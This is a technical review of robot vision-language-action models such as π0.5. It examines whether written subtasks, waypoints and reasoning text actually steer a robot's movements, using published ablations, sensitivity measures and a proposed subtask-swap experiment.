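In the Goal part, the same objects can be used in several tasks, such as putting a bowl in a drawer or on a stove. Without language, the model did about as well as if it had picked one of the ten tasks at random. These results fit the information argument well. Language was largely unnecessary in three other parts, though the model trained with language may still have used it there. In the Goal part, that model must have used its instructions to succeed so often.

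Lian and colleagues also see signs of this shortcut in more varied recordings of real robots, where the training loss was 0.13 without language and 0.08 with it. They call these losses comparable, but the loss was more than 60% higher without language, so the words evidently helped to predict the movements.

These experiments used instructions from outside the model. A subtask that the model writes itself may be even less useful to a controller that also has the task prompt, as in π∗0.6. The information it adds is then at most H(subtask | observation, prompt). With four dishes on the counter and the prompt "put the cup in the sink", the phrase "pick up the cup" adds no information beyond the prompt. If the prompt is "put the dishes in the sink" and the order is open, the phrase can still add 2 bits. Xie and colleagues make a similar argument about waypoints, that ordinary training doesn't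 force a controller with access to images and language to rely on the plan, especially if each situation in the training data has only one endpoint.

Sometimes the current images don't show which step comes next, even when the task is known. Larchenko, Zarin and Karnatak (2025), in *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model*, give a simulated example: lifting a radio and putting it back produce almost identical images. They built on π0.5 and won a 2025 competition in household tasks with a score of 26%. Instead of text, they gave the model a learned code for each of the 50 tasks and a number for the current stage. They kept the stage number stable by taking a majority vote over recent predictions.

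The vote helps because it includes information from earlier images. π0.5's planner has only the current observation and the prompt, so it could also confuse the two moments. A phrase from a few seconds earlier may help until the planner replaces it. Larchenko and colleagues say they did not test the parts of their system separately, so their win doesn't show how much the stage signal contributed.

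### Shared weights and shared activations

The planner and controller steps of π0.5 share the backbone's weights. Activations can contain information about the current prompt or the plate on the counter because they depend on the current input, but the weights can't because they stay fixed while the robot runs.

Shared weights can make the text and the movement agree even if the text didn't cause the movement. For example, if the backbone confuses bowls with plates, the planner may write "pick up the plate" and the controller may reach for a bowl because both rely on the same backbone.

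Planner and controller can connect in at least four ways:

| Connection | Example | What else can reach the movement |
|---|---|---|
| A separate controller receives the words | Hi Robot | The controller's own images and robot state |
| The same weights run again on the words | π0.5, on the likeliest reading | Three camera images and robot state |
| One continuous sequence | A single-pass version of π0.5 | The prompt, all images and anything else in the activations |
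| A latent vector replaces the words | LeVERB | In LeVERB, body readings and the previous action; in other designs, images and instructions too |

In *Hi Robot* (2025), a planner turns the user's full request into short commands, and a separate VLA computes an action chunk from each command and the current observation. The controller in *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control* (2026) also acts on both an intermediate goal and the observation. Splitting the system into two models therefore doesn't remove the direct path from the images to the actions. It does separate the two models' activations, so the controller gets the user's full request only if the engineers pass it on.

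Running the same weights again on the decoded words gives the same causal graph. In the new pass, the activations for the word "plate" contain information about the scene, but the only information they contain about the prompt is what the decoded words convey.

If the network writes the subtask and acts on it in one continuous sequence, the activations at the subtask's words could contain more information than the words themselves. As the network writes "pick up the plate", the activations at each word also depend on the prompt and images that came before. According to Larchenko and colleagues, each layer of π0.5's action expert attends to the matching layer of the backbone. If the expert attended to activations from the same pass that produced the subtask, identical words could lead to different movements under different prompts. Blocking the expert's access to the prompt's own tokens wouldn't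 prevent this, because the activations at the subtask's words would already contain some of the prompt's information.

LangForce, a system from Lian and colleagues, shows how much information activations can hold beyond the text. It adds 64 special tokens to the end of the input and passes only their activations to the action network, which computes the movement. The tokens are the same in every scene, so their text contains 0 bits of information, yet the action network gets all its information about the images and the instruction from their activations. With this design, the robot succeeded in 66.5% of trials on a set of simulated tasks.

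Token order also affects what information the special tokens carry. When Lian and colleagues place these tokens before the instruction, the mask lets the tokens attend only to the images, so their activations contain nothing about the instruction. Placing them after the instruction gives them information from both. Testing a continuous sequence by changing its subtask requires recomputing the activations from the new words onwards, but later tokens can still use the activations for the original prompt and images.

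The fourth connection uses a latent vector, a list of numbers that the network learns to use as a message. In *From LLMs to Actions* (2024), a language model writes a description of an action followed by a special token, and the token's final activation goes to the controller as a goal. On two benchmarks, this worked better than passing words alone in tasks that required reasoning or several steps. A person can read the description, but the controller receives the vector, which may contain more than the description or conflict with it.

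An action network that receives a vector isn't necessarily limited to the information in it. In *CAC-VLA* (2026), the action expert receives the observation and the original instruction as well as the latent actions. GR00T, NVIDIA's family of robot models, doesn't compress what it sends to the action network into one vector. According to Lian and colleagues, the action network typically receives the activations of every input token, and Larchenko and colleagues specify that these come from the last layer of the vision-language model. The images and the instruction can both affect the movement through these activations.

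*LeVERB* (Xue, Huang and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to the strict chain. Its humanoid controller receives a latent vector, the body's own sensor readings and the previous action, but no images or instruction, so everything it learns about the room has to come through the vector. In simulation, the system succeeded in 80% of simple visual navigation tasks and 58.5% of tasks overall.

These tasks involved walking, sitting and reaching, which need less precision than grasping the edge of a plate. The planner also sends a new vector ten times a second, so the controller gets fresh information about the scene. Xue and colleagues call the vectors "latent verbs", but a person can't read one to find out where the robot is going or type a different one to send it somewhere else.

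## What happens when the subtask step is removed or replaced

To find out whether the written subtask matters, one can stop the model from writing it and see whether the robot does worse. Black and colleagues did this with π0.5, and also had other planners, one of them a person, write the subtasks in its place. They compared seven versions of the system on four chores. π0.5 had trained on these chores, but the rooms and objects were new to it. Each chore has its own points scheme:

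| Chore | How the robot earns points | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Dishes in sink | One for picking up each of four dishes, one for placing each in the sink | 8 |
| Item in drawer | Picking up the item, opening the drawer, putting the item in, closing the drawer | 4 |
| Laundry in basket | Picking up a garment, placing it in or on the basket, getting it fully inside | 3 |
| Make the bed | Covering the sheets with the blanket, placing each of two pillows, and one extra each for a very neat blanket and very neat pillows | 5 |

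A version's score is the percentage of these points that the robot earned. Each version had about ten runs per chore, or 40 in total. Black and colleagues switched between versions during testing so that a change in the room would affect all versions alike. They excluded runs they had to cancel, for example after a robot failure. They compared averages with a two-sided t-test, which estimates how often chance alone would produce a difference at least that large.

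In their text, they rank the versions like this:

| Who writes the subtask while the robot runs | What the training leaves out | Result |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | Nothing | Best |
| Nobody | Nothing | Second-best model |
| An expert human | Nothing | Worse than full π0.5 |
| π0.5 without web data | Web images and text | Significantly worse than full π0.5 |
| π0.5 without verbal instruction | Sessions in which people directed the robot | Significantly worse |
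| Nobody | All subtask data | Significantly worse |
| GPT-4 | Nothing, but GPT-4 has no robot training | Worst |

### Training on subtasks and writing them

In the second row, the controller received the task prompt, such as "put the dishes in the sink", where it would normally receive a subtask. The network was the same one that came first. It had learned to predict subtasks but didn't write any during these runs. The version that had never seen subtask data also ran without a planner, and it did much worse. The total benefit of subtasks therefore splits into two parts:

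full − no subtask data = (full − no writing) + (no writing − no subtask data).

The first bracket shows the benefit of writing the subtask while the robot runs, and the second shows the benefit of having trained on subtasks, which Black and colleagues describe as "a significant portion" of the total. According to *π0.5 + Knowledge Insulation* (2026), a blog page from a separate robot-learning project, their bar chart places the version that writes no subtask close behind the full model, which would mean that most of the gain came from training.

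To predict "pick up the plate" from a picture, the backbone has to represent how far the chore has got and which object matters next. The action expert attends to that same backbone, so practice at writing subtasks helps the controller even when it never gets one. A small result from the blog's own project fits this account. When the project left out a similar kind of semantic training, its model made larger errors in predicting recorded movements. This measurement did not involve a robot, and the project never tested writing subtasks at run time.

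The subtask data trained π0.5 both to choose the next step and to produce movements from short labels. A version trained without the data lacks both kinds of training, so the experiment doesn't show which one the controller needed.

The first bracket is even less certain. Black and colleagues report a benefit from writing the subtask, but they use the word "significant" only for other comparisons. With 40 runs per version, a modest benefit would be hard to detect. If the scores of individual runs have a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, the average of 40 runs has a standard error of 30/√40, or about 4.7 points, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of about 6.7. The gap would then have to be at least roughly 13 points to pass the usual 5% threshold. Writing the subtask could well have helped by less than that, or not at all.

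The results for individual chores don't settle whether writing subtasks is critical. In an appendix, Black and colleagues call high-level inference "critical" for dishes and drawers because scores on both fell substantially in the version trained without subtask data. That version also didn't write subtasks, so we can't tell from its lower scores whether the writing itself was critical. A few sentences later, they list dishes and laundry among the chores on which the choice of planner matters less. Dishes may be a mistake for bed-making, which they group with laundry elsewhere in the appendix.

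### A person, GPT-4 and a weaker planner

Black and colleagues included the expert human as an "oracle" to mark the upper limit of what the controller could achieve, but π0.5 did better with its own subtasks than with the human's. One likely reason is that its own planner has practiced giving commands that suit this controller. A person might reasonably ask for the nearest plate when the controller is better at grasping the cup beside it. The person also has to watch, decide and give the command while the arms are moving. These explanations are plausible, but the experiment doesn't test them, and Black and colleagues don't describe the difference as significant.

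A trained planner does not always outperform a human one. In table-clearing tests of Hi Robot, where the planner and controller are separate models, Physical Intelligence reports 100% instruction accuracy with an expert human planning and 74% with the trained planner. Task progress was closer, at 82% and 77%.

GPT-4 came last, below even the version with no subtask data. Black and colleagues gave it a description of the task and a list of the most common subtask labels to choose from, so unfamiliar wording can't explain much of the failure. GPT-4 lacked practice at judging which label suited the current moment and this particular controller. We can infer little from this result about how a newer vision-language model would do, or how GPT-4 would do after training on robot data.

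GPT-4's poor score is more informative about the controller, which was the same in all three cases. The controller came first with π0.5's own subtasks, second with none, and last with GPT-4's. If it had ignored the text, it would have done about equally well each time. Delays in GPT-4's replies could have slowed the robot, but that alone seems unlikely to explain the drop from first to last. So the subtask text evidently affects π0.5's movements at least some of the time, and bad text can be worse than none. The score can't show which movements the text affected, because once the arm has picked up a different object, the robot sees a different scene, which also affects how it moves.

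Removing the verbal instruction sessions also made performance significantly worse, even though they made up only about 11% of the high-level data for mobile robots. Without them, the planner's training data mostly shows chores done by a person controlling the arms, and people seldom leave a plate half off the counter after a missed grasp. The learned controller moved the arms in the verbal sessions, so these sessions could train the planner to write suitable subtasks for situations the controller creates. Black and colleagues didn't test this explanation separately.

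The result for web data is harder to interpret. Leaving it out made performance significantly worse in the planner comparison, but it made no statistically significant difference in an earlier experiment in the same paper, where Black and colleagues tested the model on the same four chores. The comparisons may differ in which parts of the system lacked the data. The description suggests that Black and colleagues changed only the planner in the planner comparison. If so, the conflict is stranger, because removing the data from the whole model ought to do at least as much harm as removing it from the planner alone. The samples are small enough that chance could account for some of the conflict.

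### Why an average score can hide what the arm obeys

The score doesn't depend on the subtask text π0.5 writes. Each dish is worth two points, in any order. If the text reads "pick up the plate" and the arm takes a cup to the sink, the robot loses no points. A run with a perfect score could include a mismatch like this at every dish except the last.

For the same reason, a controller that does only slightly worse without the subtask may still follow a subtask when it gets one. It can start with any dish it sees on the counter if told only to "put the dishes in the sink", but it might go to the plate every time if told to "pick up the plate". It could earn all eight points either way. Black and colleagues show in videos that π0.5 can act on commands ranging from a whole chore to a movement in a certain direction, so it may be using a different skill when it has no subtask.

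A large loss would also be easy to misread. In a kitchen with several drawers, a robot might pick the wrong one in 40% of runs unless the text names the right one. If each mistake loses three of the chore's four points, removing the text lowers the average score by 30 percentage points, even though the text makes no difference in the other 60% of runs. In the 40% where it helps, it may affect only the choice of drawer and not how the arm grasps the item or pulls the handle.

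The choice of chores also matters. The drawer task has one item and the laundry task has one garment, and much of what the robot should do next is visible in the scene, so by the information argument a subtask can add little. A prompt like "clean the kitchen" leaves the robot far more to decide. Black and colleagues had π0.5 clean whole kitchens and bedrooms for 10 to 15 minutes at a time, but they compared planners on the four shorter chores. The subtask step could still be necessary for longer jobs even if it adds little on those four.

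### Longer reasoning that can be switched off

In *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning*, Chen, Belkhale and colleagues (2025) more carefully separated the effect of training a model on reasoning from the effect of having it write the reasoning out. They studied embodied chain-of-thought, in which a VLA writes a long passage before every action. Besides a plan and the current subtask, the passage can include the direction to move in, the position of the gripper and boxes around the relevant objects. Writing all this slows the robot. Even with special compilation on a fast graphics card, the model produced only 1 to 1.2 actions per second, while a similar model without the reasoning produced 3 to 4 on a cheaper card.

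Chen and colleagues considered three reasons why the reasoning might help. Learning to write it could improve the network's internal representation of the scene. Having it in the input during training could make the actions easier to learn. Or the extra tokens could help simply by giving the network more computation. They built several versions to tell these apart:

- **Dropout** removes the reasoning from some training examples, so the finished model can run with or without it.
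- **Pre-training** teaches the model to write reasoning and then trains it on actions alone.
- **Co-training** teaches reasoning and actions at the same time, but in separate examples.
- **Scaffolding** puts the reasoning in the input during training without teaching the model to write it.
- **Thinking tokens** replace the reasoning with 100 to 300 tokens that have no content.

They tested all of these on LIBERO-90, a set of 90 simulated tasks, and the most successful ones on a real arm with training data from BridgeData V2. Apart from full reasoning, which writes its text before every action, and the thinking tokens, every version went straight to the action in these runs:

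| Version | LIBERO-90 | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Standard VLA, no reasoning data | 67.4% | 50.5% |
| Full reasoning | 76.6% | 77.5% |
| Dropout | 76.4% | 60.4% |
| Pre-training | 72.8% | 69.4% |
| Scaffolding | 70.3% | not tested |
| Co-training | 69.3% | not tested |
| Thinking tokens | 63.4% to 63.9% | not tested |

In simulation, each version had 13,500 runs and the standard errors are about 0.4 points, so even small differences are meaningful. Full reasoning added 9.2 points to the standard VLA, and the dropout version kept 9.0 of them without generating any reasoning when it ran. Turning its reasoning back on didn't improve it. Empty tokens made the model worse, which is evidence that extra computation doesn't explain the gain, at least for a model of this size (1 billion parameters). Scaffolding differs from dropout only in that the model doesn't learn to produce the reasoning,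 and it kept less than a third of the gain. This is good evidence that much of the gain came from learning to predict the reasoning text.

Writing out the reasoning seems to matter more on the real robot. Dropout kept only 9.9 of the 27 points that full reasoning added, and Chen and colleagues report that switching the reasoning on did help there. They suspect that LIBERO-90 has so few kinds of scene that the model can absorb the reasoning during training, whereas the Bridge data is more varied. But pre-training kept 18.9 of the 27 points. The remaining 8.1-point gap has a standard error of about 6, so it isn't clear that full reasoning beats the best version that writes nothing.

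Writing seemed to help most when the target was high up (full reasoning succeeded in 58% of trials, dropout in 25% and pre-training in 33%) and when the robot had to reach for ketchup, a wrench or a mallet (67%, 22% and 0%). But when the robot had to move an object to the left or right of another, both versions that wrote nothing succeeded every time, while full reasoning succeeded in 75% of trials. Each figure comes from only a few trials. According to Chen and colleagues, the dropout version mostly failed by picking up the wrong object or hitting an obstacle, and they suggest that the boxes and the text about movement in the full reasoning would prevent these failures.

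A phrase like "pick up the plate" contains no box or direction, so the benefit of writing on the real robot may not carry over to π0.5's short subtasks. The benefit of training, however, is consistent with what Black and colleagues found. Both studies suggest that a good share of the improvement people attribute to a robot "thinking" before it moves comes from training, not from the writing itself.

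Chen and colleagues also give examples in which the robot completed the task even though its reasoning contained wrong or invented details. Full reasoning has the best average on the real robot, but in such runs the movement can't have depended much on those details.

### When the text holds a memory that the image lacks

In most of these tests, the camera shows fairly well what remains to be done. It shows less in the simulated radio task mentioned earlier, where the robot has to pick up a radio, press its button and put it back. A view of the radio in the gripper doesn't show whether the robot has already pressed the button, and π0.5's planner has no record of it. Musson and Laurent (2026) similarly argue in *Compressed Memory via LoRA Fine-Tuning for Vision-Language-Action Models* that the text π0.5 passes to its action expert discards information from earlier in the task.

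Xu, Li and Ye (2026), in *Explicit Language Memory for Long-Horizon Planning in Vision-Language-Action Models*, store that information as text. Their planner receives the prompt, the current observation and its own previous note, then writes a new note and a subtask. The note might record that the robot has moved to the radio and is about to pick it up. Once a step is done, the planner shortens its description to a few words in the past tense, which keeps the note from growing with the length of the task. The controller, a separately trained model based on π0.5, receives the observation and the subtask but not the note, so the note can affect the robot's movement only by changing the subtask.

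In one logged run, π0.5 without the memory picked up the radio and then wrote that it should place it on the table, skipping the button. With the memory, the planner wrote that pressing the button came next. Xu and colleagues give the following success rates for each stage of the radio task and of a package-sorting task, also in simulation:

| Stage | π0.5 | With memory |
|---|---|---|
| Radio: move to it | 100% | 100% |
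| Radio: pick it up | 10% | 30% |
| Radio: press the button | 0% | 10% |
| Radio: put it back | 10% | 20% |
| Package: follow it | 50% | 100% |
| Package: pick it up | 50% | 100% |
| Package: put it in the scanning area | 50% | 83.3% |
| Package: turn the barcode upwards | 50% | 50% |
| Package: pick it up again | 25% | 25% |
| Package: put it in the bin | 25% | 25% |

The averages rose from 30% to 40% for the radio and from 41.7% to 63.9% for the package. Xu and colleagues attribute the improvement to the robot keeping better track of the stages, but the individual rows support this only weakly. The largest gain in the radio task was in picking up the radio, which happens before there is any button press to remember. Even with the memory, the robot put the radio back more often than it pressed the button, so in some runs it still moved on without pressing it. Xu and colleagues note that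 the gripper can miss the button even when the subtask is right.

In the package task, the whole gain comes in the first three stages. The two systems did equally well after the scan, when a robot would seem to need its memory most because it has to know that the package can now go in the bin. The π0.5 figures also don't show the skipped scan that Xu and colleagues describe. The robot picked up the package in half the runs and put it in the scanning area equally often, which suggests that it rarely took the package straight to the bin.

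Some of the early gains may not come from memory. The system with memory has a separate planner and a separately trained controller, and the comparison doesn't include the same two models without the note. A better-trained controller alone could pick up more radios.

A harder version of the sorting task gives better evidence that memory helps. The robot had to place four packages in the scanning area, one after another and in any order. It always placed the first, with or without memory. It placed the second in 25% of runs without memory and 37.5% with it, the third in 0% and 37.5%, and the fourth in 0% and 12.5%. Here the advantage appears late in the task, where a record of finished work should be most useful. However, Xu and colleagues give no confidence intervals, and the percentages are all multiples of 12.5, which is consistent with only eight runs per system.

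On a real robot, in a short task of picking up a block and placing it on a plate, the memory raised the success rate for placing the block from 50% to 55%, or one extra success in 20 trials. According to the trial logs, the planner could also use the note to respond to a failed grasp. It could record that the robot had not secured the block, then write a subtask to reopen the gripper and try again, whereas π0.5 sometimes remained stuck until time ran out.

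## What happens when the plan is changed and everything else is held fixed

Replacing π0.5's planner changes the scene as well as the words, so a stricter test computes the movement twice from a single moment, with the same images, joint readings and random starting noise but a different plan. Xie and colleagues ran this test on their waypoint version of π0.5 and found that changing the plan's waypoints for the arm had almost no effect on the movement.

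### A version of π0.5 that plans in waypoints

In this version, the backbone receives the images, the user's instruction and the robot's state, and writes up to seven waypoints. Each waypoint consists of an endpoint *q* (the position the arm should reach), a gripper command *g* (open or closed), and a duration *d* (the number of control steps to get there). The action expert receives one waypoint at a time as a few extra tokens in its input. It computes 32 actions, the robot carries out the first *d*, and the expert moves on to the next waypoint.

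The training waypoints came from recordings of successful tasks. An algorithm picked a small number of frames so that straight lines between them stayed close to the recorded path, and it always kept the frames in which the gripper opened or closed. In recordings for the Long part of LIBERO, the median gap between waypoints was seven steps, or about a third of a second.

The expert also attends to the images and the instruction through the backbone, so it learns

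P(actions | images, instruction, robot state, waypoint).

The controller therefore has the user's full instruction, unlike the one in π0.5's published equation. Judged by success rates alone, the arrangement worked well, completing 95.85% of tasks across the four parts of LIBERO, one percentage point below the figure reported for the released π0.5.

### Measuring whether the plan matters

New starting noise alone changes the expert's movement, and Xie and colleagues use this natural variation as a yardstick. If a(*q*, ε) is the movement that the expert computes from endpoint *q* and noise ε, the sensitivity to a change δ in the endpoint is

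S = median ‖a(*q* + δ, ε) − a(*q*, ε)‖ / median ‖a(*q*, ε′) − a(*q*, ε)‖.

The numerator compares two endpoints under the same noise, while the denominator compares two samples of noise, ε and ε′, under the same endpoint. An S of 100% means that changing the plan alters the movement about as much as drawing new noise does. The same ratio can measure the effect of changing any other input.

The second measure is utility:

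U = success rate with the plan − success rate with its endpoints erased.

Xie and colleagues erase an endpoint by setting it to the arm's current position, so the waypoint specifies no movement. A positive U means the robot does worse without the real endpoints.

They calculated S on 64 saved segments of movement:

| Change to the input | Change in the movement, relative to new noise |
|---|---|
| Erase the endpoint | 0.6% |
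| Lengthen the duration by 4 steps | 19% |
| Swap the instruction | 158% |
| Swap the main camera image | 281% |

Erasing every endpoint left the robot with a plan to stay where it was. Over 500 episodes of LIBERO-Long, its success rate with this plan was 91.0%, the same as with the real plan, so U was zero. The robot must have worked out where to go from the images and the instruction.

Erasing the endpoint leaves the gripper command and the duration in place, so the result doesn't show that the whole plan had no effect. The duration had a modest effect on the movement, and Xie and colleagues did not test the gripper command separately. But a person would look at the endpoint to see where the arm is going, and editing it would not have redirected the arm.

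### Why forcing the plan into the controller backfired

To make the action expert rely more on the endpoint, Xie and colleagues calculated the displacement from the arm's current position to the endpoint, passed it through a small network, and added the result to a signal that already adjusts every layer of the expert. The expert then responded strongly to its plan, with an S of 348%, but its success rate on LIBERO-Long fell to 15%.

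They attribute this to a "displacement-integrator shortcut". In a recording, the displacement to the next waypoint is roughly the sum of the movements the expert must predict. If the gripper ends up 12 cm to the left after six steps, a network that has this displacement can predict 2 cm to the left at each step and come close to the recorded movement without using the images.

The shortcut works in training because software takes the endpoint from the recording, which is always right. When the robot is running, the planner predicts the endpoint and may be off by a centimetre or two. An expert that has learned to divide up the displacement will follow the error and miss the handle of the cup. Consistent with this explanation, the expert's response to a swapped image fell to 27% of its earlier level. All the failed episodes ran out of time.

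This version had a U of 14 points, which sounds modest until one remembers that it had only 15 points to lose. Erasing the endpoints reduced its success rate to about 1%. By this measure it was the most faithful of the three versions to its plan, and it was also close to useless as a robot. (It used a slower planner than the other two, but that planner reached 92.2% on the same tasks when the waypoints entered in the ordinary way.)

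### A repair that keeps the images in use

The second repair, normalized goal modulation, keeps the new route into every layer but makes the displacement less reliable as a shortcut. Part of the change is a gate that multiplies the goal signal by

g(t) = 0 for t ≤ 0.2, (t − 0.2)/0.3 in between, and 1 for t ≥ 0.5.

Here t runs from 1, when the movement is pure noise, to 0, when it is finished, which is the reverse of τ in π0.5's training formula. At t = 0.35, the goal signal has half its full strength. The goal can shape the movement's rough course, but the new route is closed during the final refinement, which has to depend more on the images.

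Xie and colleagues also added random errors to the endpoints during training but left the recorded movements unchanged. Dividing up the displacement then gives a wrong answer, so the expert has to check the endpoint against the images. In 15% of examples, they replaced the goal with a learned placeholder so that the expert could also work without one. They made both changes to the ordinary waypoint tokens too, because the expert could otherwise have gotten the exact endpoint from them.

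| | Waypoint tokens only | Goal in every layer | Goal with gate, noise and placeholder |
|---|---|---|---|
| S, endpoint erased | 0.6% | 348% | 42.6% |
| S, duration 4 steps longer | 19% | 106% | 26.4% |
| Response to a swapped image, relative to the first version | 100% | 27% | 82% |
| Success on LIBERO-Long | 91.0% | 15% | 96.2% |
| U | 0.0 points | 14 points | 7.4 points |

The endpoint now affects the movement, and the robot succeeds more often. But erasing the endpoints lowers its success rate from 96.2% to 88.8%, so most of the time it can do without them. Swapping the camera image still changes the movement about six times as much as erasing the endpoint does.

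Even the 7.4 points may overstate how much the robot depends on its plan, because an erased endpoint is a false target and could itself hurt performance. A fairer test of a missing endpoint would have used the placeholder, which the expert had learned to handle.

The 5.2-point gain on LIBERO-Long is 26 episodes out of 500, more than chance in the episodes would easily explain. However, Xie and colleagues trained each version only once, so some of the gain could be luck in training. They also didn't test the gate, the added errors and the placeholder separately. On a real two-armed robot, successes rose from 46 to 51 in 60 trials with the repair, but that difference could well be chance, and they didn't measure S or U there.

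In a separate change, Xie and colleagues reduced the planning delay by having the planner predict a whole waypoint in each pass through the backbone. Writing a full plan token by token had taken 57 passes in simulation. On the real robot, it had taken 1,094 milliseconds to write a plan that covered only about half a second of movement, so the arms moved just 29% of the time. Predicting whole waypoints cut the delay to 125 milliseconds, and the arms moved 66% of the time. The delay should be a smaller problem for π0.5's subtasks, because a phrase like "pick up the plate" is only a few tokens long.

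### From waypoints to words

Xie and colleagues measured the 99.4% figure on a waypoint version of π0.5, which they built for the experiment by starting from the released model and training just over 1% of its parameters. The figure does not show that π0.5 ignores the same share of its subtask text. The waypoint version's plan contains positions and no words, and it enters the action expert's own input, while π0.5's subtask enters the backbone together with the images.

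In the waypoint version, the user's instruction is the text that takes this second route, and swapping it changed the movement by 158% of the noise baseline. π0.5's controller receives the subtask where the waypoint version's controller receives the instruction, so 158% may be a better guide than 0.6% to the effect of changing π0.5's subtask. But S measures only the size of a change, so it could be the same for an arm that jerks sideways and an arm that reaches for the newly named object.

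The benchmark also made it easy to succeed without the endpoints. In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) examined LIBERO's task files and found that eight of the nine scenes in the Long part have a single task. Lian and colleagues' model had already completed most of that part without language. In the Goal part, where ten tasks share one scene, erasing the plan might have hurt performance more, but only for a controller that didn't also have the instruction.

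*CAC-VLA*, another system built on π0.5, was tested with and without its plan, but not with a different one. Its backbone predicts a compressed version of the coming movement, which serves as the plan, and a learned gate adjusts how much of this signal enters the action expert. On LIBERO-Plus, a harder variant of LIBERO with changes to lighting, camera angle and so on, the full system succeeded in 90.4% of tasks, and a version whose expert did not receive the signal succeeded in 88.0%. The signal was generally stronger while the arm moved through free space than when it was in contact with an object. If the same is true of subtask text, changing a phrase would have the most effect before the gripper reaches the plate. But the strength of a signal inside the network doesn't measure how far changing it would move the arm.

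### Changing the objects in a robot's written reasoning

Trinh and colleagues ran the closest experiment for plans made of words. They used DeepThinkVLA, a 2.9-billion-parameter model based, like π0.5, on PaliGemma. Before each chunk of ten actions, DeepThinkVLA writes a short passage about the scene and the next movement. It then computes the actions from the image, the user's instruction and the passage.

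Trinh and colleagues replaced the object names in one or both texts with other names. "Turn on the stove" could become "turn on the cream cheese box". They ran 600 episodes of each combination on LIBERO-Goal, and counted an episode as a success only if the robot completed the original task:

| Instruction | Written reasoning | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The model's own | 97.3% |
| Correct | Object names replaced | 76.5% |
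| Object names replaced | The model's own, based on the wrong instruction | 11.5% |
| Object names replaced | What the model writes for the correct instruction | 59.3% |

The runs in the last two rows used the same wrong instruction and the same starting positions. Restoring the correct reasoning raised the success rate by 47.8 percentage points, with gains on all ten tasks. Trinh and colleagues had chosen this comparison and its statistical test in advance, and the difference was significant (p = 0.001). In the runs with the correct reasoning, only the reasoning named the right object, so its words must have affected the movement.

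They had also predicted that correct reasoning would bring the robot to within 5 to 15 points of its normal performance, but the robot stayed 38 points below. When the instruction and the reasoning conflicted, neither completely determined what the robot did, and their relative influence varied greatly between tasks. With the wrong instruction and the right reasoning, the robot turned on the stove in 90% of episodes but put the wine bottle on the rack in only 10%.

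This conflict is most relevant to designs like π∗0.6, whose controller has both the prompt and the subtask. If π0.5's controller never receives the prompt, no other text can conflict with its subtask, but cues in the images still can. Which input the controller follows seems to depend on the model. Trinh and colleagues cite an earlier study in which another robot model, GraspVLA, received mismatched instructions and reasoning. It carried out the task in the reasoning 94% of the time and never carried out the task in the instruction.

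The second row, a loss of 20.8 points from changed reasoning alone, is harder to interpret because most of the replacement names belonged to objects that weren't in the scene, so the arm couldn't go for them. Trinh and colleagues looked at five recordings of the stove task. The robot succeeded in the three where the reasoning named an absent object, such as a carton of milk. In the other two, the reasoning named the cream cheese, which was on the table, and the robot went for it. Five recordings can't establish a pattern, but they suggest that the average understates how often a wrong name redirects the arm when the named object is present.

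The same change to the reasoning lowered performance much less in the other parts of LIBERO. When all four parts ran on the same software, the drop was 6.2 points in Spatial, 4.7 in Long and 3.2 in Object, compared with 19.3 in Goal. The drop was largest in Goal, where the picture alone doesn't determine the task, as expected from the information argument.

A second study of DeepThinkVLA suggests the opposite. In *When Reasoning Helps Action*, Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a separate model to steer the robot's reasoning towards true statements. Statements about whether the gripper was holding something went from 69.3% to 90.2% correct, and choices of the next action went from 68.8% to 85.9% correct, but the robot's success rate on LIBERO-Plus barely changed. In one example, the robot wrote that it had grasped the cream cheese when it was still reaching for it, and correcting the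 sentence made little difference to its movement.

The two results are compatible if the controller uses some words and ignores others. Trinh and colleagues changed which object the text named. Many of the corrections by Karnik and colleagues kept the same object and changed a claim about the gripper, whose state the controller can also get from the image. So even a clear result for "plate" and "cup" in π0.5 might not extend to "pick up" and "put down". Karnik and colleagues also tested a driving model, Alpamayo 1.5, and corrections worked there. In one scene, the model was turning left and the arrow was yellow, but it was about to drive on because the light for traffic going straight was green. It slowed down when given reasoning that mentioned the arrow and called for a stop.

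### A proposal: swapping the subtask in π0.5

No one appears to have published a controlled experiment that swaps the subtask text in π0.5 itself. The test below is a proposal, and its outcomes are all invented examples. The test needs a version of π0.5 that writes its own subtasks, which the original public release doesn't do.

The tester puts a plate and a cup on a counter, both within easy reach, and gives the prompt "put the dishes in the sink". Either dish is a sensible place to start. A scene with one obvious next step would show little about the effect of changing the subtask. *PDRVLA* (2026) reports that letting a robot model write its own subtasks raised its success on LIBERO-Plus only from 89.93% to 90.23%, so changing the subtask could make little difference there. Fifty arrangements would be reasonable, with each dish on the left in half of them and nearer the gripper in half.

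In the first part of the test, the robot doesn't carry out any of the new actions. During ordinary runs, the tester saves the controller's inputs at three moments in each arrangement: before the reach, halfway, and just above the dish. For each of the 150 saved states, the controller computes action chunks from four texts: the subtask that the model wrote ("pick up the plate"), a paraphrase ("grab the plate"), a subtask naming the other dish ("pick up the cup"), and no text at all. Each text is paired with the same 20 noise samples, which gives 12,000 chunks in total. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) uses a similar procedure to test changes to the user's instruction, replaying recorded states with matched noise and never executing the new actions.

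S would show how much the swap changes the movement, and the paraphrase would show how much of that comes from any change of wording. To find out whether the arm turns towards the cup, the tester needs a measure of direction. *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) provides one, from experiments that copied activations between runs of π0.5 and two other models:

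E = ⟨new path − original path, reference path − original path⟩ / ‖reference path − original path‖².

The angle brackets stand for the dot product, which is large when two changes point the same way. Suppose the original path ends 10 cm to the left, at the plate, and the reference path ends 10 cm to the right, at the cup. If the swap moves the end of the path to 5 cm on the right, the end has moved 15 of the 20 cm to the cup, so E is 0.75 for that point. The reference path must be obtained independently of the swap being tested, or E would be 1 by definition. A person could steer the arm to the cup from the same position and record the path.

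The same experiments give a reason to rerun the whole backbone after each swap. In π0.5, information about the target's location was present at the image tokens as well as at the words, because the attention mask lets image tokens attend to the text. If the tester replaced only the activations at the word "plate", the activations at the image tokens could still contain information about the old target.

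The three moments matter because a late swap may fail even when an early one works. *DeRail* (2026) compared four instructions during a reach for a wine bottle. Next to the bottle, the backbone still distinguished the instructions, but the differences they produced inside the action expert were a fifth to a sixth as large as they had been early in the reach. If π0.5 behaves similarly, a person who wants to redirect the arm has to change the text early.

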